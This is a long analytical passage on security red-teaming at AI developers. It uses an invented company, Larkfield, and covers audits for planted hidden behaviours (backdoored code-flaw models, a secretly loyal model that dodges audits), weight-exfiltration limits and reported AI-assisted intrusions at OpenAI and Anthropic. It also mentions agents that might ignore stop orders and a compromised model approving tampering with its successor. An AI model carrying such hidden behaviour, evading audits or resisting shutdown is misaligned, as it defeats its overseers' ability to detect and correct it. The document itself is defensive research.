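Five models are too few to measure a detection rate. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour and had an AI investigator test each one repeatedly. It identified the behaviour in 35.5% of attempts with ordinary conversation, and in 58.0% with the best extra tool, which used a second model to write many varied prompts. The investigator had ten guesses per attempt, which makes these figures generous. But it ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model even when the study appeared, so a stronger investigator might do better.

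Success also depended on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. With the best tool, the investigator succeeded more than 80% of the time on models trained on written descriptions of the behaviour. The tool helped much less with models trained on example conversations. *How to train your model organism* (2026) reports a similar pattern across 163 altered models. Auditors who questioned the models did better when a model talked more readily about its planted behaviour (a correlation of 0.79). A company that tests its auditors on models that talk readily could therefore overstate the auditors' ability, perhaps without realising it.

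A hidden behaviour is harder to find if it rarely appears. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, trained models to encourage extreme acts that would benefit one politician, but only with users who already held extreme views. Five methods of questioning never exposed the loyalty unless the auditors knew which politician to ask about, even if they knew what kind of user activated it. When they did know the politician, no method exposed the loyalty in more than 17% of attempts on any model.

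An auditor could work through a list of people and governments that might want a model loyal to them, but would need an unaltered model for comparison, because an unaltered model can also appear loyal. When auditors knew which politician and activating condition to test for, one unaltered model gave answers that looked loyal in 70% of audits.

In April 2026 Anthropic reported that its pre-release audit had failed to catch a model that the company had built to add flaws to code only after several sessions with the same memory file. The audit had succeeded in all the company's earlier exercises, but the builders had worked extensively to make the behaviour hard to discover in only one of them, the 2025 game. Anthropic's monitoring of models at work did detect the new model's harmful behaviour, and its tools for monitoring training detected the data that had caused it. An exercise that tested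 only the audit would not have shown how much the company depended on these two other defences.

Software that scans for backdoors cannot yet replace an exercise. In IARPA's TrojAI programme, evaluators ran research teams' detectors on models the teams had not seen. Detectors that looked for statistical oddities in the weights worked much better on small models than on large ones. Working backwards to find the trigger was more successful, but Reese and colleagues consider traditional methods unworkable for large language models because there are too many possible inputs. They also found that models pick up exploitable quirks without tampering, so even a correct alarm does not prove that anyone attacked the model. Removing a known backdoor completely without harming the model remains an unsolved problem.

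### Checks that don't depend on spotting the change

Because a finished model is hard to inspect, an exercise should also test the controls on what goes into it. The simplest controls use a cryptographic hash, a short string calculated from a file's contents. If anyone alters the file, its hash changes. Larkfield could digitally sign the hash of every saved version of its model and have its servers refuse any file whose hash doesn't match a signed one. Banerjee and Aarne consider signed versions the most promising defence against someone swapping the real weights for poisoned ones. A tester can put a harmlessly altered file on a test server and see whether it loads. The tester should also check whether anyone who can change the weights can also sign them.

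A signature shows that a file is the one somebody approved, but not that it was clean when they approved it. Larkfield therefore needs signed records from the beginning, showing where each batch of data came from and who changed the training code. In an exercise, the control team could alter one harmless document after the data team had approved the batch. Larkfield's investigators would then try to find out which account changed the document, when it did so, and which models had been trained on it.

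Comparing a model with a trusted copy has a similar weakness. *Has This Checkpoint Been Abliterated?* (2026) describes a method that compares a model with its original to detect whether someone has removed its refusals. The method still worked in a test where the reference was a clean related model instead of the original. It failed on both models tested when the supposed original had also had its refusals removed. An exercise could give auditors a false reference copy and see whether they verify its signature before relying on it.

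The two-person rule can cover changes to data and code as well as exports of weights, but it helps only if the second person understands the change. A volunteer could submit harmless changes whose descriptions don't match what they do, and the control team could count how many the reviewers reject. Some should come from a senior manager in a hurry, since executives are most able to demand an exception. An AI model should not be the only reviewer. Anthropic already uses Claude models to help develop their successors, and a compromised model at a company that does this could approve tampering with the next one.

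A build is reproducible if anyone who starts with the same code and settings gets an identical file. A second team can then rebuild the training software from the code that reviewers approved and check that the files match. Repeating the training itself is much harder, because it could cost tens of millions of dollars and thousands of chips working in parallel may produce slightly different weights each time.

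Larkfield could instead save 1,000 versions of the model during training and repeat 20 randomly chosen stretches between them, using about 2% of the original computation. If an attacker had tampered with 100 stretches, the chance of repeating at least one of them would be 88%. If the attacker had tampered with only one, it would be 2%. Small natural differences between runs could also hide a small change. If the training records properly list the poisoned data, repeating that stretch would reproduce the poisoning.

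For a full exercise, Larkfield needs a second version of its bribed engineer who wants to change the model. The control team should use a small model on isolated machines, describe the change in a sealed record, and mix the altered model with untouched copies without telling the auditors how many there are of each. The auditors could start by only questioning the models, then get the weights, and finally the training records, so that Larkfield learns which kind of access let them detect the change. Larkfield should count false alarms as carefully as misses. When the exercise ends, the control team has to account for every copy of the altered model and delete it, because a copy left in shared storage could end up in a real product.

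## Who runs an exercise at an AI developer, and how does it proceed?

Larkfield could now test its staff, buildings, network and model integrity. It still has to decide who should run the tests, how much help to give the testers and when to stop. RAND's security levels cover part of this, because each includes requirements for testing as well as for defences.

### What RAND and the SL5 draft ask for

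| Level | Testing that RAND asks for, on top of the levels below |
|---|---|
| 1 | The company's own security team looks for flaws at least once a year |
| 2 | An accredited outside firm reviews the system and runs a penetration test before the company treats it as secure; the company pays outsiders who report flaws, and sends its staff practice phishing messages |
| 3 | The security team runs penetration tests continuously, and testers also try to enter the buildings; an elite, well-funded outside team gets the design, the code and employee credentials |
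| 4 | The outside team has a proven record against capable foreign intelligence services; red teams attack the buildings and the software through which staff use the weights; people and programs try to get data out |
| 5 | A permanent team of top specialists searches for zero-days and other unknown flaws |

Testers need the design and code because they can't learn enough about the system in a few months without them. RAND advises companies at level 3 to assume that some attackers have studied a system for longer than its developers have. The outside team may also ask for any other access that would let it test a different part of the system.

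At level 4, some tests start with a team at the server that holds the weights, looking for ways to get data out. A program inside the protected system also keeps trying to copy itself and contact an address on the internet. If it ever gets through, the company knows the system is no longer isolated.

RAND also wants independent layers of defence, each of which should hold even if all the others fail. It asks for two layers at level 3, four at level 4 and eight at level 5. Testers attack each layer separately, and the system fails the test if any layer does. An ordinary exercise can't check that every layer holds, because it ends at the first one the testers can't get past.

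RAND's test is strict because a serious flaw in any one layer fails the whole system. If each of four layers independently has a 10% chance of a serious flaw, the system would fail 34% of the time, even though all four layers would be flawed only once in 10,000 cases. This strictness makes sense against a state. If an intelligence service has zero-days that defeat three of the layers, only the fourth protects the weights, and it has a 10% chance of being flawed.

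The SL5 draft says less about testing. Thiergart and colleagues require companies to test whether data can leave the system, but let each company choose how often. They also want companies to check a sample of AI chips before accepting a delivery, for instance by confirming that the chips reject unsigned code. The draft omits the family of NIST controls that contains red-team exercises. It covers only measures that take years to prepare, and says companies will also need most of the controls in existing high-security standards. Until a later version adds those controls, RAND's list is the better guide to testing.

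### Permission, limits and a worthless file

A red-team exercise without permission is a burglary or a computer crime, so Larkfield's chief executive signs a document that names the testers, dates, buildings, systems and permitted methods. The testers carry a copy, with the phone numbers of two people who can confirm it.

Larkfield can give permission only for what it controls. In September 2019, police in Iowa arrested two testers from the security firm Coalfire inside a county courthouse. The state's judicial branch had hired the firm, but the county owned the building, and the sheriff argued that the state had no right to authorise a break-in there. Prosecutors dropped the charges months later. Larkfield rents space in a data centre, so the landlord must also sign, and so must any supplier whose systems the testers might enter.

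Four people at Larkfield form the control team: a lawyer, the head of infrastructure, the executive who supervises the security chief, and a manager who receives incident reports. They plan the exercise on separate computers because Larkfield's AI agents can search shared documents and calendars. Otherwise, a defender who asked an agent about an odd login might get the exercise plan.

The control team forbids bribes, threats and blackmail, and puts employees' homes and personal accounts off limits. The testers may not alter any model in use or take any real weights out of the building. If they reach the real weights, they prove it by reading a harmless marker stored beside the weights, and go no further.

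The testers will try to steal a two-terabyte file of random numbers that stands in for the model's weights. It has the same format as the weights and sits on the same servers behind the same permissions. Random numbers are worthless to a thief, and the testers can't shrink them with ordinary compression. The control team keeps hashes of small pieces of the file so that it can verify any piece the testers get out.

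The stand-in should not be a trap that sets off an alert whenever anyone opens it, because such an alert would not show how well Larkfield protects the real weights. RAND does recommend fake copies of the weights with alerts of this kind, although many experts think they are ineffective. The control team also schedules routine jobs that read the stand-in, because the testers might otherwise get caught merely for touching a file that nobody else uses.

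Any member of the control team can stop the exercise. Members agree to do so if the testers disrupt a system that customers rely on, if anyone is in physical danger, or if signs of a real intruder appear. The testers must identify themselves as soon as a guard challenges them, because an armed guard who mistakes them for intruders could be dangerous. If the testers use AI agents, a stop order has to cut the agents' network connection, since an agent might not obey an instruction to stop.

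### How much data should be able to leave?

Before the exercise starts, Larkfield has to decide how much of the file someone must copy for it to count as a theft. That depends on how fast data can leave the servers. Larkfield has already considered limiting what each account can copy, but a thief could get around that by using more accounts. A hardware limit, such as a slow cable, applies to all accounts combined.

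Two terabytes is 16 trillion bits, which would take about 18.5 days to leave at 10 megabits per second. To stretch that to a year, Larkfield would have to reduce the limit to about 0.5 megabits per second. RAND suggests a stricter limit at level 4, with no more than about 5% of the weights' size able to leave in a year over all connections combined. For Larkfield, that is 100 gigabytes a year, or about 25 kilobits per second.

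But a thief doesn't need the whole file. Models still work fairly well when each weight is rounded to four bits. If Larkfield uses sixteen bits per weight, a rounded copy would take up 500 gigabytes. Many models also consist of parts that work on different inputs, and RAND warns that a quarter of the weights might be enough for dangerous capabilities. A quarter of the rounded copy is 125 gigabytes, which would leave in 28 hours at 10 megabits per second and in 23 days at 0.5. RAND therefore advises companies to set limits as if the weights were at least ten times smaller. Larkfield decides to count the removal of 125 gigabytes as a successful theft.

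RAND's experts argued heatedly about such limits, which some thought incredibly useful and compatible with normal work and others thought ineffective and very disruptive. The disagreement may partly reflect different uses of a model. Researchers can often manage with short results, but customers need much more output. If 10,000 customers are using the model at once and each receives 50 tokens per second, at about four bytes per token, the answers alone need 16 megabits per second, enough to carry the whole file in under twelve days. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that their limit works only if the model is much larger than the outputs that have to leave, and that a company otherwise needs different controls. Larkfield applies its limit to the research servers. On the servers that answer customers, it relies on software that can return text but can't read out the weights.

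To test the limit, the testers send random data over every connection at once for a day. At 0.5 megabits per second, no more than 5.4 gigabytes should arrive, and anything above that means the limit doesn't cover some route. They also look for exceptions to the limit. For example, the SL5 draft tells companies to move larger amounts of data on encrypted drives, so a thief who can get a drive approved could take data out without using the network.

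Even a very low bandwidth limit doesn't stop small secrets from being stolen. At 25 kilobits per second, sending out a 256-bit encryption key takes about a hundredth of a second, and a 100-kilobyte design document takes 32 seconds. RAND considers a model's architecture harder to protect than its weights, both because it can be described in so little data and because many more employees have to know it. A limit low enough to block such documents would also block ordinary messages. Larkfield therefore plants a fake design document and a fake key, and records separately whether the testers get them out.

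### Three attempts

Larkfield's adversary gets three attempts in a year and can learn from each one. The first starts from outside, with only public information. After two weeks, the control team gives the testers an account on one machine, to represent a zero-day. The second starts with a volunteer engineer's ordinary account and two AI agents. In the third, the outside testers and the volunteer work together. The outside attempt comes first because testers couldn't forget the network's layout once they had seen it as insiders.

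The exercise might produce these invented results:

| | From outside | As an insider | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| First alert | Day 12 | 30 hours after copying began | None |
| Someone recognised an attack | 7 days after the alert | 5 hours after the alert | During a phone call on day 5 |
| Defenders cut off access | 1 day later | 1 hour later | Within the hour |
| What stopped the attempt | A hardware key needed to log in to the weight servers | Staff disconnecting the servers | An approver who rang a colleague to check a request for a drive |
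| Stand-in data that left | None | 162 gigabytes | None |
| Planted document and key | Document | Both | Neither |

A single figure for time to detection would hide the delay between an alarm and the response to it. In the outside attempt, the alarm went off on day 12, but nobody understood it for a week. At Y-12, too, alarms went off and nobody promptly went to look. Larkfield should spend money on the people who read its alerts before it buys more alarms.

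The insider attempt counted as a theft under the rule Larkfield wrote down beforehand, even though the defenders disconnected the servers after only 8% of the file had left. The testers passed the 125-gigabyte mark after 28 hours, two hours before the first alert, so even an instant response would have come too late.

The third attempt set off no alarm. It failed because one employee was careful, and another might have approved the drive. Larkfield should record the result as luck until it has tested more approvers.

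Besides the times and amounts, the control team should write down:

- where each attempt started, and every piece of help the testers received;
- which layers the testers had already passed when something stopped them;
- how many employees noticed something odd, and how many of those reported it, without names;
- every account, device and file the testers created, so that somebody can remove them.

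Before they see the testers' log, Larkfield's investigators list everything they believe the testers took. If they find the 162 gigabytes but miss the design document, Larkfield would have gone on treating that design as secret after a real attack.

### Repair and retest

Each flaw gets an owner and a deadline. RAND's security level 3 allows seven days for critical updates on systems in daily use and two days for those on personal devices. These would be reasonable deadlines for flaws that an update can fix, but changing how colleagues approve requests will take longer.

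Larkfield reduces the outbound limit from 10 to 0.5 megabits per second, so only about 8 gigabytes could leave in the 36 hours the insider had. A retest shows that this doesn't solve the problem. The alarm is set to go off once 135 gigabytes have left, which took 30 hours at the old speed. At the new speed it takes 25 days, and the thief has 125 gigabytes after 23. Larkfield has to lower the alarm's threshold as well. If the alarm goes off at 10 gigabytes, the alert comes after about 44 hours, three weeks before the thief would have 125 gigabytes.

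Testers should first repeat the original attack exactly, to confirm that the repair works, and then vary it. If they only repeat it, Larkfield could pass by blocking one account or one route. After any large change, testers should also run new tests on the independent layers, including those the first exercise never reached.

### Who should do the testing?

Larkfield's own staff can test the outbound limit every week and know where to look for exceptions. But, as the ECB recognises in its rule for the largest banks, internal testers know too much about the defences. They may also hesitate to embarrass colleagues or the executive who sets their pay.

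The company may not want a demanding test. Nevo argues in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that AI companies bear only part of the harm a compromise could cause. For example, if a foreign state hid a backdoor in a model for use in a future war, the developer's profits would not suffer in peacetime. A company that spends heavily on security also risks falling behind competitors that don't.

A private firm is more independent and often more skilled. RAND suggests looking for people who have worked at places such as Project Zero, Google's team for finding zero-day vulnerabilities, and who know how state groups operate. But the field has no agreed standard for what an elite team should do. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) drew on more than twenty experts and leaders to rank possible improvements in AI security. It ranked specifications for top-tier red-teaming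 second for cost-effectiveness, behind a shared library of security resources.

The paper discloses a conflict of interest in that ranking. Three of its twelve authors work for Irregular, which sells red-teaming to AI companies and governments, and the firm's researchers helped design the interviews and the workshop. RAND told its independent reviewers about the conflict and asked them to check for bias. One of the three, Irregular's co-founder Dan Lahav, also co-wrote the 2024 RAND report that calls for an elite outside team. The advice may still be right, and people who have never done this work would struggle to write a standard for it. But a company that hires such a firm is often buying from people who helped define the company's needs.

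Larkfield can limit the problem through its contract. The firm's fee and future work should not depend on a flattering result, its report should go straight to the board, and it should not test defences that it designed. Changing firms every few years would help too, although each new firm means more outsiders know how Larkfield protects its weights.

Government teams can run tests that no private firm can. Nevo proposes quarterly exercises against strategically important AI systems, led by the NSA, the CIA and US Cyber Command, the military's hacking force. They would use zero-days, physical intrusion, deception and insider credentials, along with state techniques that commercial testers can't replicate. Companies would have to fix critical flaws quickly. CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards* similarly argues for having national AI safety institutes test models, because they have access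 to national security information. A government team might know which companies a foreign service is targeting this year, which a private firm has to infer from past attacks.

The same secrecy could make the results hard to use. An agency that got in with a classified method might be unable to explain it to Larkfield's engineers, who then couldn't fix the flaw. Nevo wants faster security clearances for key people in the industry, but that would not help engineers who aren't US citizens. An agency might also hold back its best zero-days, because a company that detected one could report it to the software's maker. Larkfield would also be showing its defences to a government that may regulate it, buy from it, or one day want its model. RAND's warning about intelligence services that operate against domestic targets applies here too.

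A mixture of testers would suit Larkfield best. Its own staff can run the frequent, narrow tests, and a private firm can run the full exercise each year. Government specialists can review the description of the adversary and, if Larkfield reaches level 4, attack the layers that the private firm couldn't defeat. Since Larkfield would choose and pay most of its testers, someone independent should watch the exercise and be able to declare it invalid, as the supervisor's test manager can for a bank.

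### When testers become the target

Any outside team with access to a developer's systems gives attackers another way in. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) examine this danger for outsiders who evaluate what models can do in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*. They wrote the report for RUSI, a British defence think tank, with support from Google, and consulted 39 experts. They did not consider security red teams or government testers, but much of their reasoning applies to them too.

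They rate each kind of access against seven security risks and one possible outcome, the use of a model to cause harm. The ratings roughly judge how much the access helps an attacker. Permission to change a model's internals is the most dangerous overall. Access to the computers that run the model rates high for the risks of stolen credentials and access that outlasts the job, partly because a developer may struggle to notice and revoke it. Evaluation results rate high for accidental exposure because they reveal known weaknesses. A red team's report would be worse to expose, because it describes a route to the weights that has already worked.

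Such leaks have happened. In February 2023 Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers, and the full weights soon appeared on BitTorrent, a public file-sharing network. In 2025 attackers stole access tokens for a Salesloft chatbot that many businesses had connected to their customer databases. The tokens let the attackers copy large amounts of data without breaking into each business separately. A red-team firm with several AI companies as clients would be an even better target.

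Government testers face the same problem. In July, agents in AISI's tests attacked real organisations. On 1 October, AISI published an update on the security changes it had since made to its evaluations and the work that remained.

Hurel and colleagues recommend credentials that expire automatically, hardware keys, session logs, vetting, and a check of the evaluator's security before any access begins. Contracts should require evaluators to destroy data afterwards. The developer is responsible for the technical controls and usually shares responsibility for the rest with the evaluator. These measures are compatible with RAND's advice to give red teams whatever access they need. Larkfield can let the testers read all its code on company machines that prevent copying, but only during the attempt that requires it. It can keep the full report in a locked room and give the board a version without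 the technical details.

Withholding access is also risky. Hurel and colleagues warn that developers' security concerns already leave evaluators without the information they need. Larkfield would learn little from a red team that spent its twelve weeks asking for permissions, and a real intelligence service would not have a twelve-week limit.

### What the rules require

European rules come closest to requiring such an exercise. The EU's AI Act places obligations on developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk, and a developer can sign a voluntary code of practice to show how it meets them. Signatories promise independent evaluators of their models "sufficient access, information, time and resources", but Hurel and colleagues point out that nobody has agreed what counts as sufficient. In separate security commitments, signatories state which attackers they aim to stop, including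 insiders, and agree to outside security reviews and frequent red-teaming "where appropriate", which leaves a company much of the choice about how demanding a test to run.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies mainly on public disclosure. The largest developers have to publish a framework explaining how they protect unreleased weights from theft or alteration by people inside or outside the company, and how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. The state can fine a company for failing to follow its own framework, but the law doesn't require a red-team exercise. Companies have to report a theft of weights to the state as a critical safety incident only if it leads to death or injury, so Larkfield could lose its model to a spy without having to report the theft under that provision.

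## What have outside tests and reviews of AI companies found?

Larkfield's results are invented. The public evidence about real AI companies consists mainly of a newspaper's account of confidential reviews, the companies' own statements, and two break-ins by security researchers. None of it measures whether a state could steal a model's weights.

### A rating from outside

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security reviews had found OpenAI and Anthropic highly vulnerable to hackers working for China and other states. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) gives the fullest summary. Two unnamed people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that both companies were at or just below RAND's security level 3, which is meant to stop crime syndicates and insiders but not states. Reuters could not verify the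 story. *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* (EconoTimes, 2026) keeps the "at or just below" rating, but some retellings changed it, including *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta), which puts both companies below level 3.

Anthropic objected that RAND had done the assessments without access to its internal systems. An outside reviewer may rate a company too low by missing defences it keeps secret, or too high by missing flaws that nobody has noticed. For example, no outsider could have known that Larkfield's alarm would go off two hours after the theft.

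The objection is weaker against the claim that Anthropic is not fully at level 3, because one important gap is enough to support that claim and Anthropic has disclosed one. Its safeguards do not cover sophisticated insiders, who may well include the senior researcher whom level 3 is meant to stop. Anyone reading the public documents could therefore conclude that Anthropic falls short of level 3 on insiders, though not by how much. If the reviewers reasoned this way, their rating adds little to Anthropic's own admission.

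Brianna Rosen, who once served on the White House's National Security Council and has examined both companies' security, told the Financial Times that they are "not even fully at Rand SL-3". She considers even that level far too low to protect against China. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, contrasted what the companies say about the risks of AI with what they spend on security. She thinks they could do much more and the government should require it. The Israeli news site ynet's *חשש בארה"ב* (2026) adds that better security could cost the companies a lot. That helps explain why Neuberger doesn't want to leave the decision to them.

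The difference between being at level 3 and just below it matters for defending against criminals and lone insiders, but much less for defending against a foreign intelligence service, which level 3 defences are not designed to stop.

### What the companies say about themselves

Anthropic has been unusually open about the limits of its security. According to Faisal, it said in an August 2026 risk report that its security was not good enough for models at least as capable as Claude Opus 4. That includes the stronger models it has built since Opus 4 came out in May 2025. In the same report, Anthropic called sophisticated insiders, and state attackers who use new chains of zero-days, "out of scope" for its current safeguards. Its February report had already excluded sophisticated insiders.

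Anthropic added that no frontier developer meets the higher standard and that it was investing heavily to do so. The first claim is plausible, but Anthropic presumably has no more access to its competitors' internal systems than RAND had to Anthropic's.

The other developers' statements are hard to compare with Anthropic's or with one another. The 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework recommended RAND levels ranging from level 2 for a model that could substantially help with cyberattacks to level 4 for one that could automate AI research. These are targets, so they don't show what level Google has reached.

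OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework required stronger security for models with "High" capabilities. It listed suitable controls, such as restricted access and independent audits, but did not tie them to a RAND security level. In its February 2025 framework, Meta promised to limit access to its most dangerous models to a small number of experts. It also promised to protect them from hacking and theft, as far as was technically feasible and commercially practicable.

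xAI made a more definite claim in its risk management framework of August 2025. It said its security was sufficient to prevent a motivated non-state actor from stealing critical information about its models. A red team could test that claim by imitating a well-funded criminal group. Nobody could test Meta's promise in the same way, because a team that reached the weights would not have shown that better protection was commercially practicable. xAI's wording also leaves out states, though it does so less conspicuously than Anthropic's list of exclusions. A reader who compared only the number of admitted gaps might wrongly conclude that Anthropic was the least secure of the five.

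### Hacktron at OpenAI

In July 2026 three researchers from the security company Hacktron AI used Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 to break into OpenAI employees' accounts. They began on 23 July, according to The Express Tribune's *Anthropic's Claude helped cybersecurity researchers breach OpenAI* (2026). Slashdot's *Gemini Breached Three Outside Systems, and Claude-Using Researchers Breached OpenAI* (2026) quotes them as saying they compromised several employees' ChatGPT accounts on 25 July. They reached OpenAI's code repository less than 72 hours after their first discovery, according to CBS News' *AI security experts say they used Claude to hack ChatGPT*. They published their account in September.

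Employees can connect such accounts to other services, so Hacktron thought that an attacker might also have reached staff messages, email, and OpenAI's code on GitHub. To prove this without reading anything confidential, the researchers told one employee's AI coding agent to submit a harmless proposed change to OpenAI's main private repository, then stopped without examining the source code. They did not claim to have reached any model weights, and OpenAI has said that the repository contains none.

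OpenAI responded promptly and paid the team $6,500 through its bug-bounty programme, which rewards outsiders for reporting flaws. The company says it has fixed the problems (Сизов, 2026, *Дослідники використали Claude з Anthropic для злому OpenAI*, a Ukrainian article based on TechCrunch's reporting).

The harmless change is the most worrying part of the demonstration, because an intruder who can propose a change under an employee's name might also be able to propose a damaging one, and a reviewer would then have to catch it. The employee's agent gave an outsider some of an insider's access, although nobody had recruited the employee. A company that tests outsiders and insiders separately could miss this kind of attack, because the attacker starts as an outsider and gains some insider access partway through.

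Matt Fredrikson, who runs the AI security company Gray Swan, told TechCrunch that anyone could use these tools to hack a company like OpenAI for $200 a month. He did not think OpenAI had neglected basic security. That price is strikingly low, since RAND assumes even its weakest attackers can spend $1,000. But "anyone" is an overstatement, because three specialists ran the operation and had to recognise which of Claude's findings were useful.

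### Cathedral at Anthropic

In October 2026 Cathedral, a start-up that sells AI security tools, said its AI agents had found ways into Anthropic's internal systems in less than 12 hours. Yildirim (2026), in *Former DOGE Staffers' New Startup Claims It Hacked Anthropic*, summarises a draft of Cathedral's report seen by The Washington Post. According to the draft, the agents got in through other companies' business software and reached meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers and messages on Slack, the workplace chat service. Some of those messages discussed advanced AI models, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司称不到12小时攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026).

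Anthropic confirmed that the researchers had entered a limited set of its sales, human resources and IT systems, which held business contact details for customers and partners and basic user account records. It said that they did not reach customers' conversations with Claude, its source code or its model weights. It also said that they had spent several days trying and failing to break into its own software before they turned to its suppliers' software, so the 12 hours covers only the route that worked.

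Anthropic's monitoring detected some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and the company blocked the access the same day, according to its statement in Crónica Viva's *EEUU* (2026). Anthropic found no evidence that anyone else had used the flaws. It also informed federal officials and switched off the affected software until the supplier confirmed a fix, 凤凰网 reports.

That compares well with the agency whose defenders noticed nothing for about five months of CISA's exercise. But we can't tell from "some of the activity" how much went unnoticed, and a same-day response can still come too late to stop the theft of a small file, such as a list of several thousand people's salaries, which takes seconds to copy.

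Cathedral called the intrusion a wake-up call for every company in America, because weaknesses in ordinary business software had exposed one of the country's most advanced companies. Anthropic replied that Cathedral had exaggerated the implications for national security, broken the rules of its bug-bounty programme and failed to disclose everything it had done. Cathedral said it had followed good research practice and kept its access to data to a minimum.

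Neither company is neutral. Cathedral sells protection against such attacks, and one of its founders, Gavin Kliger, was reportedly involved in a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic. Anthropic was about to list its shares. The most useful opinion comes from Alex Stamos, head of information security at the AI coding company Cognition, who reviewed the report at the Post's request. He thought the researchers had found significant problems. He also said that connecting outside applications to company systems is a huge problem for everyone, but that Anthropic could have managed it better.

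### What the two intrusions tested

Both intrusions began in software made by another company. The Express Tribune notes that OpenAI's bug-bounty programme did not cover testing the software behind the company's forum. OpenAI can't authorise strangers to attack a supplier's product, but a foreign intelligence service could attack it without permission.

Both operations were closer to penetration tests than to the kind of red-team exercise planned for Larkfield. The researchers were looking for flaws to report, and nobody specified an adversary, placed a worthless copy of the weights as a target or recorded how each layer of defence performed. Neither operation reached any weights, but this does not show that the weights were safe, because Hacktron stopped by choice and Cathedral said it had limited its own access. Cathedral's days of failed attempts against Anthropic's own software are better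 evidence of good defences, but that account comes from Anthropic.

Two published intrusions also aren't enough to show how often such attempts succeed. Researchers have more reason to publicise a success than a failure, and companies have some control over when findings are published. Anthropic's bug-bounty rules support researchers' right to publish, but ask them not to tell anyone else about a flaw until the company gives written permission. This is sensible while the flaw is unfixed, but it means the public may hear about a serious weakness long after the company does, or never.

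### The distance between the sales system and the weights

Many employees and suppliers need access to a company's sales software, but only a few people and programs need to read the model weights. A careful developer keeps the two on separate networks with separate logins, and limits how much data can leave the servers that hold the weights. An intruder who has reached a salary list may therefore be several steps away from the weights.

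Suppose an intruder in Larkfield's sales system still needs a login for the research network, permission to read the weights and a way to get 125 gigabytes out before anyone notices. If the chances of success at these steps are 50%, 20% and 10%, the theft has a 1% chance of succeeding. But if someone has pasted a working key to the weight servers into a chat message, the intruder can skip the first two steps and the chance rises to 10%. How hard it is to reach the weights from a business system therefore depends on mistakes like this as well as on the design of the network.

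Business data can also help an intelligence service even if it doesn't lead directly to a server. The service might learn from salaries and job offers which employees feel underpaid or are thinking of leaving, and from meeting transcripts who can approve access to the weights. It could then approach one of these people and carry out the rest of the operation without further hacking.

An intruder may not need any further access to steal algorithmic insights. If researchers discuss a new training method in a chat channel, an intruder who can read the channel already has it. Such theft matters more as AI companies make discoveries that are dangerous in themselves. According to Faisal, the NSA warned on 2 December that undisclosed discoveries by leading AI companies posed a "significant threat" to cryptographic systems. A description of such a discovery could be short enough to fit in an email.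 Anthropic's statement that its weights were untouched, even if correct, does not rule out that an intruder learned of one.

None of this contradicts the reported ratings, because RAND's original scale covers only weights.

### Did Anthropic meet its own standard?

Critics have also asked whether Anthropic met its own security standard. Anthropic removed sophisticated insiders from the scope of its ASL-3 standard on 14 May 2025, and announced eight days later that it was applying the standard to Claude Opus 4. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, objected that a company should not weaken a standard just before it has to meet it. If Anthropic could not yet defend against such insiders, the change at least made its policy accurate, but it also allowed the company to meet a commitment it might otherwise have missed.

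The second complaint came in November 2025, when Oliver Habryka, who runs the discussion forum LessWrong, argued that Anthropic was probably in breach even of the narrower ASL-3 standard, which was supposed to protect the weights against corporate espionage teams. Anthropic runs its models in data centres belonging to companies such as Amazon and Google, which also develop AI. Habryka argued that an espionage team at one of those companies, with a senior executive's backing, could get physical access to the machines and extract the weights.

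The answer depends partly on what counts as an insider. A technician who maintains those servers for a cloud provider has lasting access to them. That seems to make the technician a sophisticated insider by Anthropic's definition, and so outside the standard's scope. But the technician works for another company, and sending a team on the orders of that company's executives looks like corporate espionage, which the standard covered. Habryka acknowledged some ambiguity but thought the commitment covered such a team.

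The second reading makes more sense of the policy. If everyone who could obtain access to the servers counted as an insider, a cloud provider could put its spies outside the policy's scope by giving them maintenance jobs. The standard would then offer the least assurance against the companies with the easiest access.

Jason Clinton, Anthropic's chief information security officer, replied that the company applied its ASL-3 protections everywhere it ran its models, including the cloud, and had made no exceptions. He said he could not discuss particular partnerships. In his reply, he did not explain how the protections would stop a cloud provider's own staff.

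Some chips can make theft by a provider harder by keeping a model encrypted in memory while they run it, so that the owner of the building can't read it directly. But researchers with physical access to the hardware have broken some of these protections, and a provider has as much physical access as it wants. RAND considers a standard cloud data centre sufficient only for level 2, which supports Habryka's doubt but doesn't prove a breach, because Anthropic may have negotiated extra protections that it can't describe publicly.

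Anthropic replaced that version of its policy in February 2026, but any developer that rents its computers faces the same problem. Larkfield could avoid the ambiguity by stating whether its adversaries may include the data centre's technicians, managers and owners. If so, Larkfield should give the red team a technician's badge and a maintenance appointment.

### The assessments compared

| Assessment | Assessor's access | Adversary considered | Finding |
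|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews reported by the Financial Times, December 2026 | None to Anthropic's internal systems, according to Anthropic | The attackers on RAND's scale, including states | OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below level 3 |
| Anthropic's risk report, August 2026 | The company's own knowledge of its systems | Excludes sophisticated insiders and states using new chains of zero-days | Security not good enough for models at or above the level of Claude Opus 4 |
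| xAI's risk management framework, August 2025 | The company's own knowledge of its systems | A motivated non-state actor | Security sufficient to prevent theft of critical model information |
| Hacktron at OpenAI, July 2026 | None to start with; a bug-bounty programme | None specified; three researchers using Claude | Staff accounts and a private code repository reached in under 72 hours; source code not examined |
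| Cathedral at Anthropic, October 2026 | None to start with; a bug-bounty programme | None specified; a start-up's AI agents | Sales, staff and IT systems reached in under 12 hours, after days of failed direct attempts; no source code or weights reached, according to Anthropic |
| Habryka's argument about Anthropic, November 2025 | Public documents | An espionage team at a cloud provider | Probable breach of ASL-3; Anthropic says it made no exceptions for the cloud |

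## How much does a test result prove?

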